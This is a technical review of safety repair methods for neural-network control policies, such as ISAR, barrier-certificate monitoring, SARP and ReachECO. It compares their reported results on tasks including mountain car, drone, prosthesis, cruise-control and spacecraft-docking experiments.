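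| Method | Failing regions repaired, underwater vehicle (%) | Failing regions repaired, mountain car (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ISAR | 81.4 | 23.5 |
| STLGym with A2C | 81.3 | 11.1 |
| STLGym with PPO | 69.5 | 6.5 |
| STLGym with SAC | almost none | 23.9 |
| F-MDP with A2C | 70.5 | 11.5 |
| F-MDP with PPO | 80.2 | 6.5 |
| F-MDP with SAC | almost none | 27.3 |
| Mixed-integer repair | fewer than ISAR | 4.8 |
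| Minimally deviating repair | fewer than ISAR | 6.7 |

ISAR differed from the other methods more in preserving verified regions than in repairing failing ones. It lost no verified regions in either system. On the mountain car, retraining with SAC lost 89.1 per cent of them, and the two methods that learn from a model-predictive controller lost 89.1 and 91.3 per cent, though neither of those two lost any on the underwater vehicle. ISAR was not clearly better at repairing failures. STLGym with A2C nearly matched it on the underwater vehicle, and both methods with SAC repaired slightly more of the mountain car's failing regions.

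Most of these losses are probably real failures. Before the repair, the verifier proved all but 11 of the 377 mountain-car regions that had no failed samples, so it is not very conservative there.

ISAR also had the highest worst-case robustness of the methods compared. In the mountain car's successful regions, the lowest robustness averaged 0.15 with ISAR and 0.09 after retraining with SAC. The maximum possible is 0.15, because the track ends at position 0.6 and the goal is at 0.45.

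The comparison puts the other methods at an unnecessary disadvantage. Lu and colleagues retrained the policies only from start states that had failed, so nothing in the training directly protected the start states that already succeeded. After retraining, the underwater vehicle newly failed from the regions farthest from the original failures. A fairer test would also include successful start states in the training. *AeroRSI* does something similar by also training on states from successful flights, with the current policy's actions as the targets.

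For the mountain car, the predictive controller rescued only two failed runs, so the learning methods had 220 training examples. The journal version also describes minimally deviating repair as keeping the network's parameters close to the old ones. Zhou and colleagues' procedure instead keeps the actions close, and it also trains on states where the safety controller doesn't intervene. The poor result is therefore weak evidence against their full procedure.

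Even without the barrier and the check on protected samples, simulated annealing lost only 6.4 per cent of the verified regions on the underwater vehicle and 7.9 per cent on the mountain car. This suggests that much of ISAR's advantage on the mountain car comes from making small changes to the weights. The two safeguards remove the remaining losses, but the experiments don't separate their effects.

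Lu and colleagues tested shielding on individual start states. For the underwater vehicle, it made 4.9 per cent of the successful start states fail and fixed 26.6 per cent of the failing ones. For the mountain car, it made 41.8 per cent of the successful ones fail and fixed 3.1 per cent of the failing ones. The researchers attribute this to the long horizons, which make both the predictions and the search for better actions unreliable.

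These figures are doubtful, however. The text also reports that 471 of 8,910 underwater start states were fixed, which is 5.3 per cent. The mountain-car sample supposedly contained only 827 successful start states among 9,000, drawn ten from each region, but the 366 regions verified in the preprint should have supplied 3,660 successes alone.

### What protection costs

On the mountain car, ISAR left about three quarters of the failing regions unrepaired. The version without safeguards repaired 66 more. It also broke some regions that had succeeded, but it still ended with fewer failing regions than ISAR, 363 against 410. The version without safeguards is better if every start state is equally likely and equally important. ISAR is preferable if people already rely on the start states that succeeded before the repair. For example, a hospital that has approved a robot for use from certain rooms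 would not want an update to make one of those rooms unsafe, even if it fixed two others.

Such a hospital could also keep both policies and choose between them by where the robot starts. In the mountain-car study, the original policy could handle the 29 regions that the unprotected repair lost, and the repaired policy could handle the rest. This would repair 189 failing regions without losing any verified ones, as long as the system can tell which region it is starting from. Lu and colleagues reject keeping one policy per region because of the memory and computation required, but this approach would need only two policies, each with about 340 weights.

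A protective constraint can also block repairs that would have worked. *Sequential Recovery Updates for Learned Controllers under Successful-Trajectory Preservation* (2026) tests controllers that learn new skills for recovering from a push. Its constraint stops a new skill from taking over in recorded states from which the old controller succeeded, and also in similar states, whether or not the new skill would work there. In one of the four test streams, the finished controller did not use its skills in 13 conditions from which they could recover.

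The bound on ISAR's running time grows with the square of the number of regions, M, because ISAR can need up to M rounds of repair, and each round simulates every candidate from samples in up to M protected regions. The underwater study varied only distance and heading. A third variable divided into 20 intervals would multiply the number of regions by 20 and the bound by 400. The safeguards already raised the repair time from 27 to 1,560 seconds on the underwater vehicle and from 15 to 360 seconds on the mountain car.

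Verification takes far longer than the repair. At 1,975 seconds per region, checking all 900 mountain-car regions once takes about 494 hours of processor time, or more than 12 hours on the 40 processors used for the preprint. ISAR needs this check before and after the repair.

Network size is another obstacle. The two policies have about 1,200 and 340 weights, and 100 random changes per round were enough to find improvements. In a network with millions of weights, a random change is much less likely to help, so the search would probably need to try far more of them.

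ISAR preserves success from these start states, but not the way the policy achieves it. If the car took 110 steps to reach the top instead of 60, it would still succeed and its robustness wouldn't fall, because robustness depends only on how far the car gets. Neither version of the paper reports the reward before and after the repair, or how much the policy's actions changed.

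## Repair guided by a learned judge of safety

ISAR tests every candidate policy by simulating it from thousands of start states. Three other methods replace much of this simulation with a learned judge of safety. Like MORTAR's predictor, the judge is a function trained to estimate whether a state or an action will lead to a violation. Here, an optimiser uses these estimates to change the policy's weights rather than single actions. If the estimates are wrong, a repaired policy that is rated safe may still violate the specification.

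### Removing counterexamples one round at a time

The first method, by Boetius and Leue, builds on a general procedure called counterexample-guided repair:

1. Search for start states from which the policy becomes unsafe.
2. Add them to a list of counterexamples.
3. Among the weights that make the policy safe from every start state on the list, find those with the highest expected return.
4. Search again, and stop when no start state fails.

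The full repair problem has one constraint for every possible start state, and there are usually infinitely many. Each round solves an easier problem that includes only the constraints on the list. If the search is guaranteed to find a counterexample whenever one exists, any policy the loop returns is safe.

However, the loop may never end. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) gives a simple example. A model with a single weight θ outputs θ − x. The output must not be negative for any x between 0 and 1, and θ should be as small as possible, so the right answer is θ = 1. If θ starts at 0, a search for the worst violation returns x = 1, and the next round sets θ to 1. But a search that returns an arbitrary violation might find x = 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, and so on towards 1/2. Each round raises θ only far enough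 to fix the latest violation, so θ stays below 1/2 and the loop never ends.

Their results on when the loop ends are as follows:

| Model | Inputs covered by the specification | Does the loop always end? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Bounded region with flat sides | Yes |
| Single neuron | Box | Yes |
| Neural network | Bounded region | Unknown |
| Neural network | Unbounded region | No |
| Any of these, if the search returns arbitrary violations | Any | No |

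The two positive results assume a linear specification and a search that returns the worst violation. In the models they cover, the worst violation can always be found at a corner of the region, and only finitely many corners need ruling out. In a neural network, the worst violation can lie anywhere in the region and can move whenever the weights change. A policy with a bounded set of start states falls at best under the unknown case, because its safety also depends on how the environment responds.

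This may matter little in practice. Boetius and colleagues repaired networks for tasks such as recognising digits and avoiding aircraft collisions, and found no practical drawback to stopping each search at the first violation. On the larger networks, stopping early usually led to a faster repair than looking for the worst violation, though it often took more rounds. But those specifications concerned single outputs rather than the behaviour of a closed loop over time.

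### A safety critic in place of the simulator

In reinforcement learning, step 3 takes a lot of computation because checking each set of weights requires simulating a run from every start state on the list. Following the gradient through a whole run is also unreliable, because the policy acts at every step and the effects of a small change multiply. If each step enlarges the change by 10 per cent, a hundred steps enlarge it almost 14,000 times.

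Boetius and Leue therefore train a safety critic, a network that estimates

V(s) = minimum over time of c(s_t), for the run that starts in s,

where c is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. V is the robustness of the rule "always safe". The optimiser then only has to find weights for which the critic's estimate is at least zero at every start state on the list.

If the critic wrongly gives a counterexample a positive score, this constraint already holds, so the optimiser does not change the policy to fix that failure. Before each change to the policy, the method therefore retrains the critic to give a negative score to every listed start state from which the policy currently fails. It then adjusts the policy until all the scores are zero or higher, and simulates the policy from the listed start states to see which still fail. If any do, it retrains the critic and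 adjusts the policy again.

This inner loop can also run forever. The first policy update may stop the old failures from occurring, so the critic is no longer trained on them. The next update may then return the policy to its original weights, restarting the cycle. To prevent this, Boetius and Leue suggest keeping the earlier unsafe runs in the critic's training data.

The published design, however, defines the critic as a function of the state alone, so once the critic is trained, changing the policy's weights can't improve the score of a given start state. The suggested remedy for the endless loop has a similar problem, because the same start state may be unsafe under the old policy and safe under the new one, but the critic can give it only one score. A critic that also takes the action as input would be a better fit.

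Boetius and Leue report no experiments, so it is unclear how many rounds a repair would take or how often the critic would mislead the optimiser.

### Barrier functions and early warnings

The second method trains a different kind of judge, a certificate function, which proves that a policy is safe if it meets certain conditions. Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, mainly use barrier functions. A barrier function B gives every state x a number such that:

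- B(x) ≥ 0 in every start state;
- B(x) < 0 in every unsafe state;
- dB/dt + B(x) ≥ 0 wherever B(x) ≥ 0, where dB/dt is the rate at which B changes as the policy runs.

The third condition allows B to fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero, so it can never become negative. A system that starts with B at zero or above therefore never reaches an unsafe state.

Suppose a robot drives towards a wall at a constant 0.5 metres per second and must stay at least 1 metre away. Let B be its distance from the wall minus 1. B falls by 0.5 per second, so the third condition fails as soon as B drops below 0.5, which happens 1.5 metres from the wall. A monitor that checks this condition can warn one second before the robot breaks the rule. At that point the barrier function no longer proves that the robot is safe, though the robot may still brake in time.

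For policies that must reach a goal, Yu and colleagues use a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else, and always decreasing until the system reaches the goal. A monitor can detect immediately when this function rises, whereas no finite run can prove that a policy has violated the requirement to approach the goal eventually.

Yu and colleagues assume that the repairer can run the system but has no equations for it. Their basic monitor estimates dB/dt from two successive observations and flags any state that is unsafe or breaks one of the conditions. A predictive version estimates how soon the system could reach such a state under maximum acceleration towards it and warns when that time is too short.

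The flagged states become training data. Yu and colleagues sort them into start states, unsafe states and states where B is at least zero, and retrain the policy and the barrier function together to minimise

mean of max(−B, 0) over the start states
+ mean of max(B, 0) over the unsafe states
+ mean of max(−dB/dt − B, 0) over the states where B ≥ 0.

Each term is zero when its condition holds. Only the third term involves the policy, because dB/dt depends on the policy's actions. The optimiser can reduce that term by making the policy turn away from danger earlier, or by reshaping B until the old behaviour no longer counts as a violation.

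### What the drone experiment found

Yu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated delivery drone that has to avoid 1,024 other drones. They started with a policy and barrier function trained by an existing method. They monitored 1,000 two-minute runs, retrained both networks, and measured the results over 50 further runs. For comparison, they also retrained the policy with a simple monitor that flags only unsafe states. The last three columns give percentages of time.

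| Monitor used for repair | Violations found | Drone outside the unsafe set | B ≥ 0 | Third condition holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | – | 93.99 | 87.03 | 45.38 |
| Simple monitor | 878 | 96.61 | – | – |
| Basic certificate monitor | 548 | 99.13 | 100.00 | 90.66 |
| Predictive monitor, three settings | 146 to 1,000 | 98.67 to 99.09 | 100.00 | 90.11 to 91.67 |

Repair with the basic certificate monitor cut the time in unsafe states from 6.0 to 0.9 per cent, while repair with the simple monitor cut it only to 3.4 per cent. The early warnings therefore seem to be more useful as training data than the collisions. In a separate test with both a barrier and a Lyapunov function, the repaired drone was safer and reached its destination in fewer steps on average.

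But 0.9 per cent of a two-minute run is about one second, and a single moment in an unsafe state violates a "never" rule. Yu and colleagues don't report how many runs contained a violation, so the results don't show how often the repaired policy met its specification.

The table also shows a fault in the repaired barrier function, B. A valid barrier function is negative in every unsafe state. Before the repair, B was negative 13 per cent of the time and the drone was in unsafe states 6 per cent of the time. After the repair, B was never negative, yet the drone still spent almost 1 per cent of its time in unsafe states. If the last two figures come from the same runs, B must have been wrong every time the drone was in an unsafe state.

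Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee a correct certificate or a safer policy, although they never saw a repair make a policy worse. They recommend the method for policies that are already safe at least 90 per cent of the time.

### Mixed-integer repair and SARP

If a rule concerns only the policy's output, repair needs no learned judge. *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair* (Majd, Clark and colleagues, 2023) uses such rules for a powered ankle prosthesis, such as keeping the commanded angle between −14 and 24 degrees. Its method, mixed-integer repair, changes one layer of the network. The method uses a variable equal to 0 or 1 to represent whether each neuron is off or on. A solver can then find the weights that best fit the original training data while satisfying the rule on every sample in the repair set.

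The guarantee covers only those samples, of which the experiments used 150. Among 2,000 other samples, the repair fixed between 93 and 99 per cent of the violations, depending on the type of rule, and introduced new violations in fewer than 0.2 per cent of the samples. Repairs took up to ten hours. For two of the three types of rule, changing only the last layer could not satisfy the constraints, which may partly explain the poor results of last-layer repair in Lu and colleagues' comparison with ISAR.

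A rule such as "never collide" depends on what happens after the action, so the solver can't check it from the output alone. Majd, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Repairing Neural Networks for Safety in Robotic Systems using Predictive Models*, therefore add a network that predicts the consequences. They call the method SARP, for Safety-Aware Repair with Predictive models. It first trains a policy π₀ to imitate human demonstrations, and then changes all its weights to minimise

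‖π_θ − π₀‖² + Σ λ·g + (μ/2)·Σ g²

over the states in the demonstrations. The first term keeps the repaired policy's actions close to those of the imitating policy. Each g measures how far a predicted outcome breaks a rule, and is zero if it doesn't. After every round of training, SARP increases the weights λ and μ if the model still predicts violations.

Suppose the original policy drives at speed 1.0 and the model predicts a collision risk at speeds above 0.8, so that g = max(speed − 0.8, 0). With μ = 5 and no λ term, the lowest loss is at a speed of 0.857, which still breaks the rule. Raising μ to 50 lowers the speed to 0.808, but no finite μ brings it to 0.8. With λ = 0.4, the lowest loss is at exactly 0.8, which is why SARP uses both kinds of penalty.

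### SARP in a hospital and on a prosthesis

In the first experiment, a simulated wheeled robot had to reach different rooms in a hospital. Majd and colleagues recorded half an hour of joystick driving to train the policy and three hours of random driving to train the collision model. They compared SARP with two methods of safe reinforcement learning, constrained policy optimization (CPO) and a policy with a learned safety layer. Both methods started from the same imitating policy. The table gives results over 200 test runs for the versions that received a reward only at the goal.

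| Method | Runs that reached the goal (%) | Time steps without a collision (%) | Hours of simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 68.7 | 74.4 | 0.5 |
| SARP without λ | 89.8 | 92.7 | 3.5 |
| SARP | 98.1 | 97.8 | 3.5 |
| CPO, short training | 74.4 | 99.3 | 3.5 |
| CPO, long training | 96.8 | 99.7 | 25.5 |
| Safety layer, short training | 78.2 | 99.8 | 6.5 |
| Safety layer, long training | 94.1 | 99.9 | 24.5 |

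SARP was much better than the original policy on both measures, and it reached the goal more often than either alternative with far less simulation. But it was less safe. It came within 0.3 metres of an obstacle, which counted as a collision, in 2.2 per cent of time steps, compared with 0.3 per cent for CPO after long training.

Majd and colleagues also repaired the policy with less accurate collision models. The share of time steps without a collision stayed above 94 per cent, but the robot reached the goal in fewer than 90 per cent of runs when the model's accuracy was below 96 per cent. This is probably because false alarms steer the robot away from routes it needs. The paper lists only the range-sensor readings as the model's input, but the model presumably also received the robot's action, since otherwise changing the policy could not change the prediction.

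The second experiment used a real ankle prosthesis, with one person walking on it. One rule limited the pressure on the heel to 50 newtons per square centimetre, and another limited how fast the ankle angle could change. The repaired policies obeyed both rules in the walking tests. One policy had no pressure readings as input but still kept the pressure within its limit, because the repair had used a model that predicts pressure. However, in situations that had been safe before the repair, that policy's error in predicting the ankle angle rose by 30 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for the policy that had pressure readings.

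### How optimisation exploits the judge's errors

Searching harder for a good predicted score can make the real outcome worse, as MORTAR's results in the peg task suggested. If a judge wrongly passes one unsafe policy in twenty, an engineer who checks a single unsafe policy has a 5 per cent chance of a false pass. An optimiser that tries 50 unsafe policies and keeps the first one that passes has about a 92 per cent chance, assuming the errors are independent.

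Research on safe reinforcement learning has measured this effect in cost critics, which predict how much a policy will violate a constraint. According to *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), training a policy to minimise the predicted cost leads the critic to underestimate the real cost. The low estimates become training targets for other states, so the error spreads. In the paper's experiments, a standard algorithm severely underestimated the cost and often broke the constraint. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) likewise traces violations during training to underestimated costs.

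*Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) explains why such errors matter more for safety than for reward. A reward critic that puts every value 10 points too low still ranks the actions correctly, but a safety critic's estimate is compared with a fixed limit, so an error of the same size can make an unsafe action look acceptable.

A common remedy is to train several critics and use a pessimistic estimate, such as their average predicted cost plus a multiple of the spread between them. *When World Models Lie* (2026) applies a similar idea to safety filters that use a learned model of the environment. The filter sets a margin from the model's recent prediction errors and judges safety by the worst outcome within that margin. However, pessimistic estimates also rule out some safe actions, and critics trained on the same data may all make the same mistake.

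### Checking the result without the judge

Two of the three repair methods, one by Boetius and Leue and the other by Yu and colleagues, require a check separate from the judge before they finish. In Boetius and Leue's method, the critic guides the changes, but simulation determines whether the listed counterexamples are gone, and a separate search looks for new ones. An error in the critic therefore adds extra rounds but doesn't make an unsafe policy pass. The repaired policy is proven safe only if that search is a verifier.

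Yu and colleagues' procedure repeats monitoring and retraining until the monitor finds no more violations, including any actual entry into an unsafe state. This check covers only the observed runs, so it can't prove the policy safe, and the drone still entered unsafe states after the repair. SARP's repair loop has no outside check. It stops when the predictive model that guided the repair finds no violation in the demonstrations. Majd and colleagues suggest that a reachability tool could cover a wider range of states, but this would still only prove something about the model's predictions. They ran their tests in the simulator and on the prosthesis after the repair.

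Later work adds outside checks to certificates. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, verify a barrier function while the system runs, but only in the region the system could reach within the next few seconds. This requires a model of the system's motion but not access to the policy. In a simulated satellite docking task, they tested a barrier function that had failed a full verification. The monitor found a fault in 5 of 323 runs with a lookahead of 4 seconds, and in 181 with a lookahead of 20 seconds. The check took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, well within the control interval of 100 milliseconds.

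*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that needs no model. It is designed for random systems, where a barrier function should not get worse on average, and it accumulates statistical evidence against the barrier function during each run. An engineer can set the chance of a false alarm per run, for example to 5 per cent. In one simulated system, 43 per cent of runs became unsafe. Stopping at the alarm reduced this to 23 per cent, and retraining the policy and barrier function on the recorded runs reduced it to 0.04 per cent from the same start states. In another system, the monitor raised an alarm in 47 per cent of runs although none became unsafe, because only the barrier function was wrong.

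Cao and colleagues also tested the monitor on a robot arm with deliberate faults, such as commands rotated by 180 degrees. Stopping at the alarm cut the share of unsafe runs from 46 to 11 per cent. Many of the remaining failures happened within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had enough evidence to raise an alarm.

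## Patching a policy from a failed safety proof

The repairs described so far use a formal proof, if at all, only to check the policy before and after its weights change. ReachECO, a method by Kresse and colleagues, uses a failed proof to work out which actions to change, changes them, and repeats the proof until it succeeds. "ECO" stands for engineering change order, chip designers' term for a small correction to a finished circuit.

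### Following boxes of states

A safety proof has to cover infinitely many start states, and a simulation follows only one at a time, so reachability analysis tracks boxes of states instead. A box gives a range for each state variable, such as a distance of 20 to 22 metres and a speed of 4 to 5 metres per second. At each time step, the analysis computes new boxes that contain every state the system could reach from the old ones.

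This requires knowing which actions the policy might take in a box. With an ordinary neural network, a tool can only estimate a range of outputs, and an error in one step enlarges the box for the next. In an example from *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (Tian, Zhi and colleagues, 2022), a standard tool's margin of error for the network's output grew from ±0.98 to ±4.47 in a single time step.

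They avoid the problem by training abstraction-based policies, which divide the state space into a grid of cells and take the same action everywhere in a cell. A fixed layer in front of the network replaces each state with the borders of its cell, so the network can't distinguish two states in the same cell. One step of the analysis then works as follows:

1. Cut each box along the cell borders, so that every piece lies in one cell.
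2. Run the network once for each piece. The result is the exact action for every state in it.
3. Use the equations of motion to compute a box that contains every state the piece can reach under that action.
4. Merge neighbouring boxes, because otherwise their number could grow exponentially.

In the worked example, the cells are 0.1 wide, and a box with x₁ from 0.15 to 0.25 and x₂ from 0.15 to 0.30 overlaps four of them, which divide it into four pieces. In the piece with x₁ from 0.15 to 0.20 and x₂ from 0.20 to 0.30, the action is 0.5. Starting from that piece, after 0.1 seconds x₁ lies between 0.172 and 0.232 and x₂ between 0.25 and 0.35.

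Merging makes the analysis less exact. In another of their examples, two boxes, each 0.08 by 0.10, merge into one that is 0.17 by 0.12. About a fifth of the merged box lies outside both original boxes, but the analysis has to treat all of it as reachable.

The grid seems to reduce performance only a little. Tian and colleagues trained policies for seven tasks with two to six state variables, and the policies with a grid earned about as much reward as ordinary networks.

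### What the proof covers

Kresse and colleagues certify a policy as safe for H steps if none of the boxes computed for those steps overlaps the unsafe set. The boxes also cover the states between time steps, because otherwise the analysis could miss a fast car passing through a thin obstacle between steps.

The proof can also cover unlimited time. If every box at step 41 lies inside the boxes from step 40, the system can never leave the step-40 boxes. So if the analysis has found no unsafe state by step 40, the system will never reach one.

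If a box overlaps the unsafe set, either the policy is unsafe or the box is too large, and no algorithm can decide which for every system. *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998) proved this for hybrid automata, which combine a finite number of modes (such as a valve being open or closed) with continuously changing quantities. The proof uses two-counter machines, very simple computers that can carry out any computation. For each machine, it constructs an automaton that reaches a certain state exactly when the machine halts. An algorithm that could always decide whether an automaton reaches a given state would therefore also decide whether any program halts, which is impossible. Whether an automaton reaches a given state is undecidable even if its only continuous quantities are ordinary clocks and one stopwatch that can pause.

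This rules out a general algorithm, but particular systems can still have exact answers. In the cruise-control task below, a short formula gives the safe states.

### Why the last action is often the wrong one to change

Imagine a car driving towards a wall. At each time step, the policy either keeps the speed or cuts it by 1, and the car then moves forward by its new speed. It crashes when the gap to the wall reaches zero. The original policy never brakes, so the car passes through these states:

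| Gap | Speed | Distance needed to stop | Can braking still prevent the crash? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4 | 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 | Yes |
| 5 | 4 | 6 | No |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | No |

The last action before the crash comes at gap 1, where braking is too late because the car would still move 3 units. Braking is also too late one step earlier, at gap 5. The repair has to change the action at gap 9, where the car can stop with 3 units to spare.

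The losing set contains every state from which no sequence of actions can prevent a violation. In this example it includes speed 4 at gap 5. Engineers who know the losing set only have to forbid every action that leads into it. For most systems nobody knows it, so ReachECO can start with just the unsafe states and add another state once it has established that every action available there leads into the set.

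### From failing boxes to new actions

The procedure alternates between following the boxes forward and searching backward for a place to intervene:

1. Compute the boxes for the next time step. A box fails if the policy's action could take it into an unsafe state or a known losing state.
2. Turn each failing box B into an obligation (B, h), which requires actions that keep every state in B safe for the next h steps. At first, h is 1.
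3. Search for such actions. An action counts only if it is safe now and each box it can lead to also has a safe action, and so on for h steps.
4. If there are none, go back to the box from which the system entered B, and increase h by 1. If B is already a start box, give up and return "unknown".
5. Otherwise, store all the safe continuations as a constraint. Then choose one action for each cell so that all the constraints hold together, staying close to the original policy.
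6. Resume the forward analysis from the earliest step that the changes could affect. Stop when the analysis reaches its step limit or the boxes stop reaching new states.

Step 4 increases the horizon h so that the search still covers the moment of the original failure. For the car, the search fails at gap 1 with h = 1. It fails again at gap 5 with h = 2, because the car brakes to gap 2 and then hits the wall. It succeeds at gap 9 with h = 3.

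However, one of the continuations it finds there only delays the failure. The car would brake to speed 3, hold that speed for a step and then brake to speed 2. After these three steps it would be at gap 1, still safe but unable to stop in time. If ReachECO chose this continuation, the next forward pass would find the new failure and add another constraint. ReachECO would reject the continuation immediately if it had already recorded speed 2 at gap 1 as a losing state.

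Constraints can also conflict. Suppose two boxes lie in the same cell in front of a post. To avoid the post, the car has to steer left from one box and right from the other, but the cell can have only one action. ReachECO then goes back a step, because steering earlier may keep one of the boxes out of that cell. If the conflicting constraints all begin at the start states, it can't go back any further and returns "unknown".

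Merged boxes can cause false alarms. Before repairing a failing box that came from a merger, ReachECO recomputes it from the separate boxes. If the failure disappears, no repair is needed, and later passes keep those boxes separate.

### An exact patch in the circuit

Kresse and colleagues apply ReachECO to differentiable weightless controllers, policies designed to run quickly on low-power chips (Kresse and Lampert, 2025, *Differentiable Weightless Controllers*). These policies first convert each measurement into bits by comparing it with a series of thresholds. With thresholds at 10, 20 and 30 metres, a distance of 24 metres becomes 1, 1, 0. The thresholds also form the borders of the cells. The bits then pass through layers of small lookup tables, each of which typically reads six bits and outputs one. Finally, the policy counts the ones in each action's output bits and looks up the action's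 value for that count.

Training uses approximate gradients because lookup tables aren't differentiable. The resulting policies did about as well as ordinary networks on four of five simulated robot tasks. On the fifth, HalfCheetah, their median return was 7,500, compared with 11,500 for ordinary networks.

A repair adds a correction to the count:

π′(x) = π₀(x) + Σ g_q(x)·Δ_q,

where g_q(x) is 1 if the state x lies in the repaired cell q and 0 otherwise, and Δ_q is the correction stored for that cell. To recognise a distance between 20 and 30 metres, the patch only has to check that the 20-metre bit is on and the 30-metre bit is off. It makes the same kind of check for every other measurement. If the original count is 70 and the correction is 15, the circuit looks up the action for 85. In all other cells the correction is exactly zero. The patch runs alongside the original circuit and adds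 no delay.

Cascioli and colleagues describe a similarly narrow repair for decision trees, which adds one extra tree for each faulty decision. The policy grows with every fault, and the extra trees don't correct any faults that testing missed. Cascioli and colleagues got much better results by editing shared leaves. A ReachECO patch doesn't spread to other cells either, but this matters less because the analysis covers every state reachable from the start region.

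A patch can alter runs even in the cells it leaves unchanged. Once the car brakes at gap 9, it arrives at gap 6 with speed 3, a state it didn't reach on its original run. Every later state may differ too, even where the policy's action is the same as before. A repaired cell may also contain states where the original action was safe, and the patch changes the action in those states too. The reward can therefore rise or fall, and the number of changed cells is a poor predictor of which will happen.

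### What the guarantees mean

Kresse and colleagues prove that ReachECO is sound, meaning that any policy it certifies is safe for the stated horizon from every start state in the given region. The proof assumes that the equations of motion are correct and that the boxes never omit a reachable state.

They also prove that the procedure terminates, whereas Boetius and colleagues showed that counterexample-guided repair can run forever. Each new constraint rules out the policy that has just failed, and a finite grid with a finite list of actions allows only finitely many policies. But the cruise-control grid has 82 × 82 = 6,724 cells with 12 options each, so the number of possible policies has more than 7,000 digits, and the theorem gives no useful limit on the running time. The proof also assumes that the solver in step 5 finds a valid combination of actions whenever one exists, which a solver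 with a time limit may not do.

Completeness means that ReachECO finds a repair whenever one exists, but only among policies that use the same grid and pass the same cautious box analysis. The strongest version of the theorem also requires the search to try every possible action, which Kresse and colleagues call "largely aspirational". In practice they search a short list of actions, and the guarantee covers only repairs that choose from that list or keep the original actions. An answer of "unknown" therefore doesn't show that no safe policy exists.

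None of the theorems guarantees the smallest possible repair. Finding it is NP-complete even in simpler finite games, so ReachECO searches for at most 60 seconds for a repair closer to the original policy, then accepts the best one found.

### Cruise control

In the first experiment, a car approaches another from behind and must avoid hitting it. The car in front drives at constant speed. The state is the distance between the cars and their relative speed. The policy acts every 0.1 seconds and can brake at up to 100 metres per second squared, about ten times the acceleration of gravity and far more than an ordinary car can manage. At a closing speed of v metres per second, the car therefore needs a gap of more than v²/200 metres to avoid a crash. At 40 metres per second, a crash is unavoidable once the gap is 8 metres or less.

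Kresse and colleagues trained five policies and tested each in 1,000 runs, of which 12 to 33 per cent ended in a crash. After the repair there were no crashes, and the proof covers unlimited time. The start region contained about 96 per cent of the safe states in which the cars were approaching each other within the chosen maximum distance.

The average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861, mostly because the policies no longer incurred the penalty of 2,000 for crashing. If a run that ended in a crash earned about −2,000 in total, the original policies averaged about 3,880 on their other runs, so the repaired policies drove about as well as the originals did when they didn't crash.

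The running time depended heavily on what ReachECO knew about the losing set. These are the average times for distances of up to 30 metres:

| Information and search | Seconds |
|---|---|
| No losing states beyond the unsafe set, 11 actions | 163 |
| Learns losing states during the repair, 11 actions | 29 |
| Starts with part of the losing set, 11 actions | 11 |
| Learns losing states during the repair, tries only full braking | 5 |
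| Starts with the exact losing set | 3 |

For distances of up to 100 metres, some searches had to look at least 11 steps ahead. With 11 possible actions at each step, that gives about 285 billion sequences, so the general search was no longer feasible. ReachECO still succeeded in 19 seconds when it tried only full braking, and in 2 seconds with the exact losing set. Restricting the search to full braking builds in knowledge of how to avoid a crash, although Kresse and colleagues describe this version as using only knowledge of the unsafe states. In many tasks, the right evasive action is less obvious.

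They also compared ReachECO with other repairs at 100 metres. Actions range from −1 to 1, and the last column shows the average change over all sampled states.

| Method | Proved safe? | Seconds | States with a changed action (%) | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO with exact losing set | Yes | 2 | 8.2 | 0.036 |
| ReachECO with full braking only | Yes | 19 | 12.6 | 0.057 |
| Fine-tuning the same policies | Yes | 25 | 96.9 | 0.324 |
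| Fine-tuning an ordinary network | Yes | 1,760 | 47.8 | 0.036 |
| Adding a local patch to an ordinary network | Not checked | 88 | 1.2 | 0.003 |
| Retraining an ordinary network on an STL reward | No | 47 | 41.4 | 0.151 |

Fine-tuning changed the original policies almost everywhere, even though half of the training examples were safe actions from those policies. The retrained networks still led to crashes from some start states near the edge of the losing set, and some earned much less reward than before.

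Kresse and colleagues conclude that ReachECO changed behaviour less than fine-tuning did. This is clearly true for policies of the same type, but the fine-tuned ordinary network's behaviour changed by the same average amount as that of the better ReachECO version. The ordinary network also needed less repair, since it had crashed in only 12.7 per cent of runs before fine-tuning. The local patch made the smallest changes, but the available verifier couldn't analyse the patched network.

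The original circuits had about 1,270 lookup tables. The ReachECO patches added 129 (10 per cent) with the exact losing set and 211 (17 per cent) with full braking only.

### Docking a spacecraft

The docking task has four state variables, two for position and two for velocity. The spacecraft has to slow down as it approaches the dock, and its speed in metres per second must never exceed

0.2 + 0.002054 · distance in metres.

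At 100 metres, the speed limit is 0.41 metres per second. At the nearest corner of the start region, the spacecraft may already be moving at 0.396 metres per second, just under the limit of 0.403 there, so even a small overestimate by the analysis can make the proof fail.

This is a standard test for verification tools. In the latest round of an annual competition, no tool could prove the supplied neural network safe for 40 seconds from the full start region (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). One tool succeeded after its developers halved the range of start velocities.

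Kresse and colleagues used a larger start region and followed the boxes until all of them had reached the dock, which took more than 850 one-second steps. They certified all three of their policies:

| | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe runs from the start region before repair (%) | 100 | 100 | 75.9 |
| Safe runs from a circle 130 metres from the dock before repair (%) | 100 | 95.6 | 96.0 |
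| Cells changed | 5 | 0 | 3,309 |
| Lookup tables added | 50 | 0 | 6,400 |
| Lookup tables added by the naive patch (estimate) | 92,000 | 87,000 | 120,000 |
| Reward before repair | 3.066 | 2.994 | 3.003 |
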